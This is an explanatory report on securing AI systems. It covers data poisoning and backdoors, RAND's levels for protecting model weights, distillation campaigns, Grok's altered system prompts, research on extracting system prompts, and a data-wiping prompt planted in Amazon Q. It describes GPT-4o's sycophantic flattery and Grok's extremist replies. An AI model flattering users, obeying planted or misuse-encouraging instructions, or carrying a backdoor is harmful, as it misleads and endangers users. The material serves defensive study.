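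Honest user ratings can also make a model worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, which made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the added ratings and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

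The tests before release missed the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and the new version did well on its other automated tests. A small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The fault was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which was possible because it still had that version. The rollback took about a day.

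### What hashes, records and filters catch

Less than a month later, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance from US agencies and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025) treats both 2023 attacks as viable threats and tells organisations to protect user feedback as carefully as training data.

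It recommends that dataset compilers defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of every item, and that downloaders discard anything that doesn't match. This only detects changes made after the hash was computed. Suppose a compiler hashes a picture in March, and in June an attacker buys the domain and replaces the picture. Anyone who downloads it in July will get a different hash and reject it. But if the attacker had put the bad picture there in February, the compiler would have hashed that one, and July's check would pass.

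Strict hash checking also discards good data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues rechecked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images and found 2.9 million still online. Only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, largely because websites resize and recompress pictures. A downloader that enforced the hashes would have lost 62% of the surviving images. Six of the datasets in the study have since added hashes, but three newer ones came out without them.

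Hashes can't verify pages crawled from the open web, because there is no approved original to compare them with. NSA, CISA and FBI suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many sites, and advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it. Requiring many sites would stop an attacker who had bought a single domain, but would be less effective against a program that posts the same comment on thousands of sites.

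The guidance also calls for a signed, append-only record of data changes. Whoever revises the data signs the new version, and training stops if the record fails a check. These signatures expose only changes made after signing.

Recording the sources and dates of data, as the European standard recommends, doesn't detect poison either, but it lets the shop remove the affected items without discarding the rest. For ratings, the record should include the customer's account, the date, the model version and the full conversation, because without the conversation the shop can't distinguish a vote for a false refund promise from any other vote.

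Filtering can remove data that was bad from the start, but it has to be extremely thorough. If an attacker plants 25,000 documents and a filter catches 99% of them, 250 get through. Many filters look for odd strings or unnatural text, but the most effective documents in the agent experiment were ordinary prose. Graf and colleagues also tested the practice of having a model rewrite web pages before training. The rewriting removed the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

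One proposed defence is to judge a text by where it came from as well as what it says. A developer could strip out comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare two copies of a page and flag new text. These measures can catch a well-written lie, though they would also discard many honest comments. A waiting period also helps. Editors on English Wikipedia reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a developer who held a snapshot for a day and then applied the editors' corrections would remove most of the bad edits. A shop could hold new ratings for a week and look for sudden bursts from a few accounts.

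The fine-tuning experiments showed that a hundred times more clean data made little difference to the effect of poisoned data. This undermines advice from NSA, CISA and FBI, which had suggested five months earlier adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" it.

### Limiting votes, testing and retraining

The limit on each user's influence should be a fixed number of votes, not a percentage. If the shop let one account supply up to 1% of 10,000 ratings, that account could cast the 100 votes that were enough in the fake-news experiment. If it counted at most two ratings in each round of training from each customer who had bought something, an attacker would need 50 accounts with purchases. The shop should also leave out conversations in which the customer dictated the wording of the answer. That would catch the coin-flip trick, although an attacker could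 look for a less obvious way to get the same reply.

Held-back tests catch changes that these limits miss. The shop could write 200 questions about refunds and deliveries, keep them out of the training data, and have staff mark the model's answers against the shop's policy. Some questions should come from angry or mistaken customers, because a sycophantic model does worst with them. Customers' votes shouldn't count towards the marks, or the shop would repeat OpenAI's mistake.

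Such tests can still miss a backdoor, because a well-made one causes no visible change. An abrupt change can also happen without an attack, as when GPT-4o changed within two days. The joint guidance is therefore only partly right that an abrupt change in performance points to an attack and a gradual one to natural drift.

Once the shop knows that it has trained on poisoned data, it is safer to restore the last known good release, remove the bad items and fine-tune again than to keep training the poisoned model on clean data. Souly and colleagues tried continued clean training on a model with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and the backdoor faded slowly and unevenly.

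If the poison was in the pretraining text, the laboratory may have to retrain the model from the beginning, and the shop can only wait or switch to another model. The joint guidance recommends asking model suppliers to certify that their training data contained nothing known to be compromised. This certificate is useful, but it can't cover poison that nobody has found.

Hu and colleagues therefore think that checking an agent's actions before it takes them is more practical than guaranteeing clean data. For the shop's assistant, ordinary code does this by enforcing the refund limit.

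## Protecting model weights from theft

Anyone can download the furniture shop's base model, so the shop gains nothing by hiding it. The shop's fine-tuned weights need ordinary protection, because a thief might reconstruct some customers' complaints from them. A laboratory that sells access to a closed model has far more to lose. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), describes how such a laboratory could protect its weights from theft. Tampering with published weights, as in the malicious files on Hugging Face, is a separate problem.

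RAND cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also escapes the laboratory's monitoring and usage limits, and the laboratory can't revoke stolen weights as it can a stolen access key. By early 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and RAND cites leaks at both Meta and Mistral.

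### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It then defined five security levels (SLs), based on the type of attacker a system at each level should withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, encrypted weights, two-step login |
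| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, records of every access, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted interfaces, two-person approval, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Separate hardware for the weights, confidential computing, limits on all outgoing data |
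| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |

The same intelligence agency can appear in both of the last two rows. The top agencies can run more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to resist, but they give only a handful of targets the effort that SL5 is meant to resist.

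Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. From SL3 upwards, RAND also recommends independent layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail. It recommends two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may know of many software flaws that the developers have not found.

RAND presents these lists as a guide, not a standard. A laboratory could adopt every SL3 measure and still lose its weights to a criminal group that found an unlisted attack route.

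### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND's catalogue has 38 attack routes in nine categories.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Finding an exposed key |
| Undermining the access system | 4 | Breaking its encryption |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy |
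| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Imitating a model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a small device |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier |
| People | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Several of these routes featured in the incidents at LiteLLM and Hugging Face, and RAND found real examples of the vast majority of them. A strong defence against one category does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a laboratory with excellent encryption can still lose its weights if a researcher leaves a copy on a forgotten server.

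The experts also scored how feasible each route is for each kind of attacker. Eight routes are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states, though the scores are rounded opinions. The experts largely agreed about less capable attackers but disagreed much more about states, physical break-ins and spying. Publicly known cases are a poor check on their opinions, because many of the national security experts said that most of the best-resourced attacks they knew of had never become public.

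### Fewer copies, fewer people and narrower interfaces

To guard its weights, a laboratory has to know where they are. At security level 2 (SL2), it keeps them off laptops and either blocks copies that break its security rules or regularly searches its network for such copies. At SL3, it keeps the weights in a few managed locations, and several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each new full copy. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make a full copy.

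Most researchers need to use the weights but not to read them, so RAND proposes three kinds of interface at SL3. The first is a set of approved services that accept and return text or support a fixed set of training operations. The second lets staff run any code on a machine that limits how much data comes out. The third lets them work freely in a room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices.

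Approving a service requires careful review, because code that looks harmless can leak the model. For example, if a function returns one weight per call, an engineer could extract the model by calling it a trillion times. Popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work give full access to the weights, so they fit none of the three options.

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to use them. Once they are decrypted, an intruder who controls the machine can copy them. Confidential computing addresses this with a sealed area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. In RAND's design, this area creates the decryption key, never releases it, and runs only code that the laboratory has audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out only the answer.

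RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step. In mid-2024, however, confidential computing on graphics processors was still immature and did not protect against physical attacks on the hardware.

There was also agreement on the threat from insiders, who start with access that an outsider has to steal. RAND recommends background checks for all staff, further screening every six months for those who can reach the weights, and training for employees in how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Department of Defense finding that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports making reporting easy, but it also suggests that in most cases nobody noticed anything, so a laboratory needs technical barriers too.

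One such barrier is to require two people to approve any change to sensitive code. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours so that other staff can see the change and block it. The delay addresses the method used against LiteLLM in October, when one attacker held two engineers' tokens.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

The weights of a leading model take up so much space that a laboratory can make theft slow. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. There are eight bits in a byte, so a connection that carries 100 megabits per second needs

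(10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds

to copy it, or about 22 hours. An intruder could finish over a weekend. If the laboratory cuts the limit to one megabit per second, the copy takes about 93 days, and the staff have three months in which to notice it.

A thief may not need the whole file. RAND points out that models still work well when compressed to half a byte per weight. Many models also consist of parts that work on different inputs, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities.

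| What the thief copies | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 1,000 gigabytes | 22 hours | 93 days |
| A compressed copy | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| A quarter of the compressed copy | 125 gigabytes | 3 hours | 12 days |

RAND therefore advises laboratories to set limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is.

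RAND's examples show how hard it is to set output limits. For researchers who run their own code, RAND suggests keeping total output below 1% of the model's size per year, which is 10 gigabytes for this model. It also suggests allowing up to 50 researcher accounts one gigabyte a month each. One researcher would exceed the yearly limit in the eleventh month, and all 50 together could take out 600 gigabytes in a year, more than a full compressed copy. To steal that much, an attacker would have to control many accounts for months without anyone noticing, but the allowances still add up to 60 times RAND's yearly limit.

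At SL4, the limit covers everything that leaves the protected machines, including answers to customers. RAND's example limit is 5% of the model's size per year, or about 1,600 bytes per second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 400 tokens per second, enough for about ten customers at 40 tokens per second each. The laboratory could apply this limit to each machine separately, but an intruder with access to 1,000 machines could then collect a full copy of the model in about a week.

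RAND accepts that the right figure needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work at all. The arithmetic suggests that the limits suit research clusters better than machines that serve the public, because research clusters need to send out little data.

### What the laboratories have committed to

In May 2025, Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that includes limits on outgoing traffic. Its systems monitor bandwidth for unusual use and can block the traffic. Anthropic wrote that it expected the limits to become low enough, over time, to make it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low. The work was also useful because Anthropic first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

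The Anthropic report on ASL-3 also lists controls on which software employees' computers may run, formal procedures for changes, and two-party authorisation. These measures protect the weights against non-state attackers, which is close to the aim of RAND's SL3 and well short of SL5.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers directly to RAND's levels, recommending controls in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has its own scale and requires stronger security for models with "High" capability. For the next category, "Critical", OpenAI committed to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

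Outsiders have little evidence of how well the laboratories meet these commitments. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading laboratories are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on SL4. This is one person's informed guess because, according to the speaker, no laboratory states its level publicly.

### Two incidents in October 2026

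On 26 October the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026) that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary and job offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

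Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems, but said they never reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security and of not disclosing all its tests. Cathedral replies that it accessed as little data as possible.

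If Cathedral did hold back, the intrusion is weak evidence about how far a real thief could have gone. The exposed salaries and job offers could still have helped a thief choose whom to bribe, and the internal messages could have revealed who works on which model. RAND's SL3 covers this kind of weakness by requiring any supplier whose software could reach sensitive material, not only weights, to be as secure as the laboratory itself.

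RAND's scale ranks attackers by their resources as well as their skill, but at the time of the intrusion Cathedral was a few months old and had four founders. If AI agents let a small team attempt what once took a large one, a laboratory may need SL3 or SL4 measures against attackers that RAND would have ranked lower in 2024.

The other case involved a suspected insider. On 30 September, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a camera to the room, which filmed an engineer checking behind the television. Officers arrested the engineer on 9 October. Prosecutors allege the engineer used or tried to use a device to intercept conversations, but have not proved this in court, and the complaint does not give a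 purpose for the recordings.

OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that the person had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. It is less clear what the device recorded. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that the device's contents were encrypted.

A recorder can capture a discussion of a model's architecture, though not a trillion weights. It might also capture executives discussing how the company guards its weights. RAND considers architecture harder to protect than weights because far more people need to know it and an engineer can memorise it. RAND's SL3 includes a sweep for unauthorised devices about once a month. OpenAI found this recorder about two days after someone installed it, much sooner than monthly sweeps would normally have found it.

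### Copying a model through its answers

Limits on outgoing traffic do not stop a customer from asking a model questions and training another model to imitate its answers, which is called distillation. The copy is usually less capable, but it can acquire skills that cost the original laboratory a great deal to develop. RAND lists distillation among its 38 routes, along with model extraction, in which an attacker tries to work out the weights from a model's responses.

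Laboratories also routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and the dispute is about distilling someone else's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

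The 16 million exchanges averaged about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A per-account limit low enough to stop the campaign would therefore also annoy honest customers. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 64 gigabytes of text, all of which would have left Anthropic's systems as normal customer traffic.

RAND had recommended looking for unusual patterns across all users at once, so that a laboratory could detect an attack spread over many false accounts, and Anthropic's defences follow the same idea. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, xskill's summary of Anthropic's statement, lists classifiers that look for suspicious requests, behavioural "fingerprints", stricter checks on new accounts and sharing information with other laboratories. It also reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within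 24 hours. Thousands of supposedly unrelated accounts switching together would stand out, even though an ordinary customer might switch just as quickly.

A laboratory can also make each answer less useful for training an imitation. Some interfaces show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token, which gives an imitator much more to learn from than the chosen token alone. RAND suggests adding a little noise to these probabilities. This would make them less useful to researchers who need exact values, and an imitator could still train on the text.

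The evidence for the campaigns comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three laboratories. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the laboratories' models improved, which depends on what they asked and how they used the answers.

The furniture shop could distil its inference provider's model without meaning to if it trains on its best-rated conversations, because that model wrote some of the answers. Before training on them, the shop should check whether the provider's terms allow it. If they don't, the shop can label each stored answer with the model that wrote it and leave out those from the provider's model.

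### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Companies that develop the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so this rule may not require them to report espionage.

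New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, far less than the cost of training a leading model.

The EU's rules are more specific about security. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code must state which attackers they intend to withstand, including at least insiders and non-state outside groups. This minimum roughly matches RAND's SL3. The code also covers hardened interfaces, insider threats and independent testing of the defences. Its security commitment does not apply to models less capable than one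 whose weights anyone can download.

### What the highest level would cost, and what it would buy

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible". It would require new hardware, such as sealed devices that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no working example, and thought laboratories would probably need help from national security agencies.

The experts disagreed about the upper end of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a laboratory must limit access to a few dozen people or fewer. RAND reports these views without resolving them, and there are no results from an SL5 system because nobody has built one.

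RAND's higher security levels would make research harder. Under SL5, researchers who need direct access to the weights would have to work on site, on an isolated network, with a colleague present. No more than 50 gigabytes could leave that network each month, and several people would have to review any data that left. If a production system failed, staff could not plug in an outside device to repair it. Even at SL4, RAND expects the popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict security review because they have so many dependencies. A laboratory would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own.

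Open-weight models make SL5 security harder to justify. Suppose a state steals a closed model's weights two months after its release, and a freely downloadable model matches it at eight months. The theft gives the state a six-month lead over everyone who waits for the open model. If SL5 slowed the laboratory's research by a third, the laboratory would lose four months of progress every year to prevent that lead.

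This argument works well for a model that is only slightly better than its open rivals, the kind the EU's code exempts. It is weaker for a model with a dangerous ability that open models lack. Six months of private access to a model that excels at finding software flaws could do lasting harm, since the agent at Hugging Face needed less than five days to gain control of several clusters. A thief could also take a model that the laboratory has not released, which would lengthen the lead. If Anthropic's accusations are correct, the size of the gap also depends partly on copying. Moonshot and MiniMax publish open-weight models, so better defences against distillation might make open models trail by longer.

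The cost of SL3 is easier to justify, because criminals and disgruntled employees threaten a laboratory whether or not its models are dangerous, and many of the same measures protect its customers' data. A laboratory could reserve the stricter levels for the few models that need them and let most of its researchers work on smaller or older ones. But it has to start preparing before it has a model that needs them, because RAND expects some SL5 measures to take years to build.

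## Grok's altered system prompt and the control of prompts

A system prompt is far smaller than a model's weights. It takes seconds to copy, and anyone with the right access can rewrite it almost as quickly. In 2025, changed instructions caused problems three times at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X.

### Three changes in six months

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's search instructions included an order to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. According to The Decoder (2025), an employee had made it believing it would help, and xAI reversed it after users complained. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI pointed out the employee used to work for OpenAI. Babuschkin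 also admitted that code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including one about why business software is hard to replace. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI called the edit unauthorised and conceded that it had circumvented the company's review process for prompts. xAI did not name the person or publish the added text. Grok's replies to users who asked attributed the edit to a "rogue employee", but those replies do not establish who made it.

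xAI announced three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- A team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

The third episode began less than eight weeks later. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated some code that feeds into Grok, and the update unexpectedly brought back old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of the instructions to see which ones matter. They blamed three lines: one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", one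 that told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and one that told it to reply like a human and be engaging. In threads full of extremist posts, these instructions led Grok to post more extremist content.

xAI had changed the prompt in another way at around the same time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. That line is not among the three that xAI blamed. But when two changes go live within days of each other, staff need a record of both to work out which one did the damage.

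### How a few lines reach every answer

One edit to a system prompt affects all the product's users at once, without any retraining of the model. Developers also train models to give the system prompt priority over what users write. In its safety framework, xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards against malicious use and also uses them to instruct Grok not to deceive people. Someone who can edit the prompt can therefore remove a safeguard as well as add a political opinion.

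As models get better at following system prompts, they also get better at following harmful ones. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports the results of an automated audit that included system prompts encouraging misuse. Grok 4 cooperated in 16% of those cases and Grok 4.20 in 32%, an increase xAI calls a side effect of better instruction-following. On agent tasks without such prompts, the two models were close, at 16% and 18%. On a simpler test of single harmful requests, Grok 4.20 refused nearly every request, even when the attack was in the system prompt, so the weakness seems to appear mainly in longer and more elaborate scenarios.

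Ordinary code review doesn't work as well for prompts, because the effect of a sentence is harder to predict than that of a line of code, and a badly chosen sentence doesn't cause a crash. The three lines from July read like harmless advice about style, and xAI needed experiments to identify them even after it had seen the results. Lines can also interact, and nobody will test all 435 pairs in a 30-line prompt. If a company keeps its prompt on a settings page instead of with its code, the people who review code may never see changes to it.

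### Which of xAI's remedies lasted

Within two months, xAI's published prompts were incomplete. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in their history. xAI was updating the GitHub page by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live.

The updates then stopped for at least several months. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, dates the last update to December 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, also showed no changes for about six months and listed the repository as inactive. The system card for Grok 4.20 is from April 2026, so the published prompts probably predate that model. xAI's December 2025 framework lists four kinds of information the company may publish,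 and system prompts are not one of them.

The extra review is harder to judge from outside because xAI's May statement did not specify the new checks. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, was still requesting those details in July. The July fault also came through a code change, which a rule requiring review of every prompt edit might not have covered.

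Monitoring has lasted longest, at least in xAI's framework, which still describes staff watching Grok's public replies and responding rapidly. In July, however, xAI took at least three hours or so to switch the bot off. It noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed live until about three in the afternoon, 16 hours in total. The OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) reports that X was investigating Grok again in March 2026 over racist posts. Users had prompted those posts, so the system prompt may have had nothing to do with them.

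### Change control for a prompt

The furniture shop can manage its system prompt much the way a careful company manages code. It already keeps the prompt in git, so it has the log of changes that the European standard recommends. A second person should also approve every new version.

Staff must not be able to skip approval. xAI had a review process in May, and somebody bypassed it. The shop's server can enforce approval by refusing to run any prompt whose hash isn't in the inventory, provided that no single account, including the owner's, can add hashes on its own.

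The server should hash the assembled standing instructions that the model receives, not just the file that staff edit. In July, Grok's old instructions came in through another piece of code, and a poisoned chat template can add text in the same way. Details that vary between customers, such as an order number, must stay outside the hashed part.

Before a release, the shop should run the old and new prompts on the same questions and compare the answers. The number of questions it needs depends on how often a fault appears. If a fault affects a share p of replies, the chance that n randomly chosen questions reveal it at least once is

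1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A set of 100 random questions has a 99.4% chance of triggering a fault that affects 5% of replies, but only a 9.5% chance of triggering one that affects 0.1%. The set should therefore also include deliberately awkward questions, such as those in the shop's held-back test, and some that try to draw the assistant into politics. Someone also has to read the answers with the particular change in mind.

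The table applies these controls to Grok.

| Control | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person's approval | Reviewers missed the change | Somebody bypassed the review | Might not have covered the old instructions |
| Tests before release | Needed a question about Musk or Trump | Almost any question would do | Needed a thread of extremist posts |
| Hash check on the full instructions | No help if reviewers had approved the text | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |

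An audit log should record who wrote, approved and released each prompt version, and it should be sent to the same separate system as the shop's other logs. Each stored conversation should also include the number of the prompt version in use, so that staff can find every customer who received answers under a bad prompt.

Finally, one person should be able to restore an earlier approved version of the prompt alone, so that the shop can fix a fault quickly. Two people have already agreed to that version. If restoring it needed two people again, a fault at night would last until a colleague woke up. New wording should still need two people, so the shop also needs a second person on call for faults that an earlier version can't fix. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote new instructions overnight to limit the damage from GPT-4o's sycophancy.

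A small shop could certainly review one prompt a month, though developers who adjust prompts constantly may object that these controls slow them down. Anthropic has published prompts at roughly that rate. The Future of Life Institute counts 25 for 13 models in about 22 months. Anthropic may make other changes that it doesn't publish.

### Extracting a hidden prompt

Change control protects the prompt's integrity. Its confidentiality is harder to protect, because the model needs the prompt as input and anyone can ask the model to reveal it.

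*Just Ask* (2026) studies an attacker who can only send messages to a commercial model and read the replies. The attacker knows nothing about the prompt or the defences and must stay within the provider's usage limits. The experimenters had no original prompt to compare with, so they judged success by consistency. Repeated attempts with one technique had to give stable results, and different techniques had to produce text with similar meaning.

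Repeating the extraction is a sensible test, since a model that is inventing a prompt will tend to invent a different one each time. It isn't proof, because a model could leave out the same paragraph on every attempt. Anthropic publishes the prompts for the Claude apps, so researchers could compare an extracted prompt with the real one.

Some methods extract a prompt without requesting it. One called output2prompt sends the model a fixed set of ordinary questions and reconstructs the prompt from the answers. Training a model to refuse requests for its prompt would not stop this.

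*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026), from November, covers agents, which have more complex prompts and more restrictions on what they output. Its method, ExtraHerO, uses a template of how such prompts are organised to recover them one part at a time. The paper also proposes a better measure of success, adversarial utility, which is how much the stolen text helps with a further attack, such as hijacking the agent's task. This measure is more relevant to the shop than the share of words recovered, because a thief may gain a lot from the rule for approving refunds without a human but nothing from the assistant's greeting.

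Extraction also happens outside research experiments. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection, includes what it presents as the full prompts of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Readers usually can't confirm such texts, but Anthropic did confirm one extraction. According to the Future of Life Institute, a user recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens from Claude Opus 4.5 that describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have. The document was training material, so the model reproduced it from its weights rather than from its prompt.

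A model's refusal to show its prompt is not good evidence that the prompt is secure, or even that its owner wants it secret. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of xAI's Grok 4, would not show its prompt. Willison first thought the restriction was deliberate, then added that it might be a display fault. One reply seemed to contain the prompt, but the text might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a web search.

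### Trade secret or public document

Companies have reason to keep their prompts from competitors and attackers. The November paper calls prompts key intellectual property, and a competitor who copies a well-tested prompt saves the work of writing one. The paper's measure of adversarial utility is also based on the assumption that a prompt can help an attacker, who learns from it which tools an agent has and which rules to get around.

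The opposite view is that a prompt will leak sooner or later, so nothing in it should depend on secrecy. Suppose the shop's prompt contained its inference provider's key and a line allowing refunds below €50 without a check. Anyone who extracted it could run models at the shop's expense and ask for €49 back on every order. If the gateway holds the key instead, and ordinary code checks each order before issuing a refund, the extracted prompt reveals only some advice on tone. The same applies to access rules. The model may ignore an instruction not to show one customer's orders to another, but it can't reveal those orders if the database returns only the logged-in customer's own.

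The evidence supports writing every prompt as if the public will read it. The shop can still keep its prompts private to make copying a little harder, as long as a leak would be no more than an annoyance.

The case for publishing system prompts is stronger when millions of people use a laboratory's chatbot, because outsiders can then check what the laboratory has instructed the model to do. Babuschkin made this argument after the February edit, which users had noticed because they could see the instructions: "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason".

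Few laboratories publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute examined nine companies and found no transparency about system prompts at seven: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. It credits xAI, despite the old repository, and Anthropic, which has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic is the only major laboratory that publishes its prompts. Anthropic's published prompts omit the descriptions of the model's tools and don't cover customers who use Claude through its API. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model.

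### Amazon Q: a malicious prompt in an official release

Developers also take in instructions written by other people, often without thinking of them as part of their supply chain. In July 2025 an intruder planted a prompt in the official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant for the Visual Studio Code editor. The prompt was meant to make the assistant wipe data.

The intruder told the news site 404 Media that they had proposed a change to the extension's public repository on 13 July and been handed administrator credentials "on a silver platter", according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2025), broadly agrees. It says that the intruder used an access token to add code to the repository, and that the release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

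That version came out on 17 July. Amazon acknowledged the problem on 23 July and released a clean version the next day, according to TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*. A three-day cooldown would have been too short here, though it would have been ample in both LiteLLM attacks.

AWS found that a syntax error stopped the planted code from running and that no customer's systems changed. The intruder reportedly meant the code only as a warning about Amazon's security. That may be true, but users had no way of knowing it, and they avoided harm because of either the syntax error or the intruder's restraint. The extension had over 964,000 installations across all its versions.

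A token with narrower permissions would have blocked this route, as it would have at LiteLLM. Requiring a person to review the changes before each release would also have blocked it, provided that person read the prompts as well as the code. A malware scanner might not flag an English instruction for an assistant to delete files.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its user's computer. People extend it with "skills", add-on packages for new tasks, and many get them from a public registry called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone could upload a skill to the registry, according to The Hacker News (2026).

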